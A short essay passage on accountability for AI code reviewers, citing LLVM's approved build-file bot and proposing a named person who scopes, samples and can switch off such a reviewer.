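If older checks behave more predictably than an AI reviewer, that is a reason to limit what the AI reviewer may approve alone. It isn't really a reason to require a human signature, because a tired person's verdicts vary too.

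Even LLVM makes an exception for a bot, approved by its governing council, that uses language models to help maintain one set of build files, the instructions for assembling the program. The job is narrow, and mistakes in build files usually show up quickly as failed builds. People also decided beforehand that the bot was worth having, so someone is accountable for the decision to run it, though perhaps not for each change it makes.

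A company could treat an AI reviewer in the same way and name a person who decides which changes it may approve, examines a sample of them and can switch it off. That person would be responsible for thousands of approvals and have enough authority to fix the reviewer when it goes wrong. But they couldn't explain most of the individual changes, which LLVM expects its contributors to be able to do. If a customer asked why a stranger could open their invoice, they would have to wait while somebody read the code for the first time.
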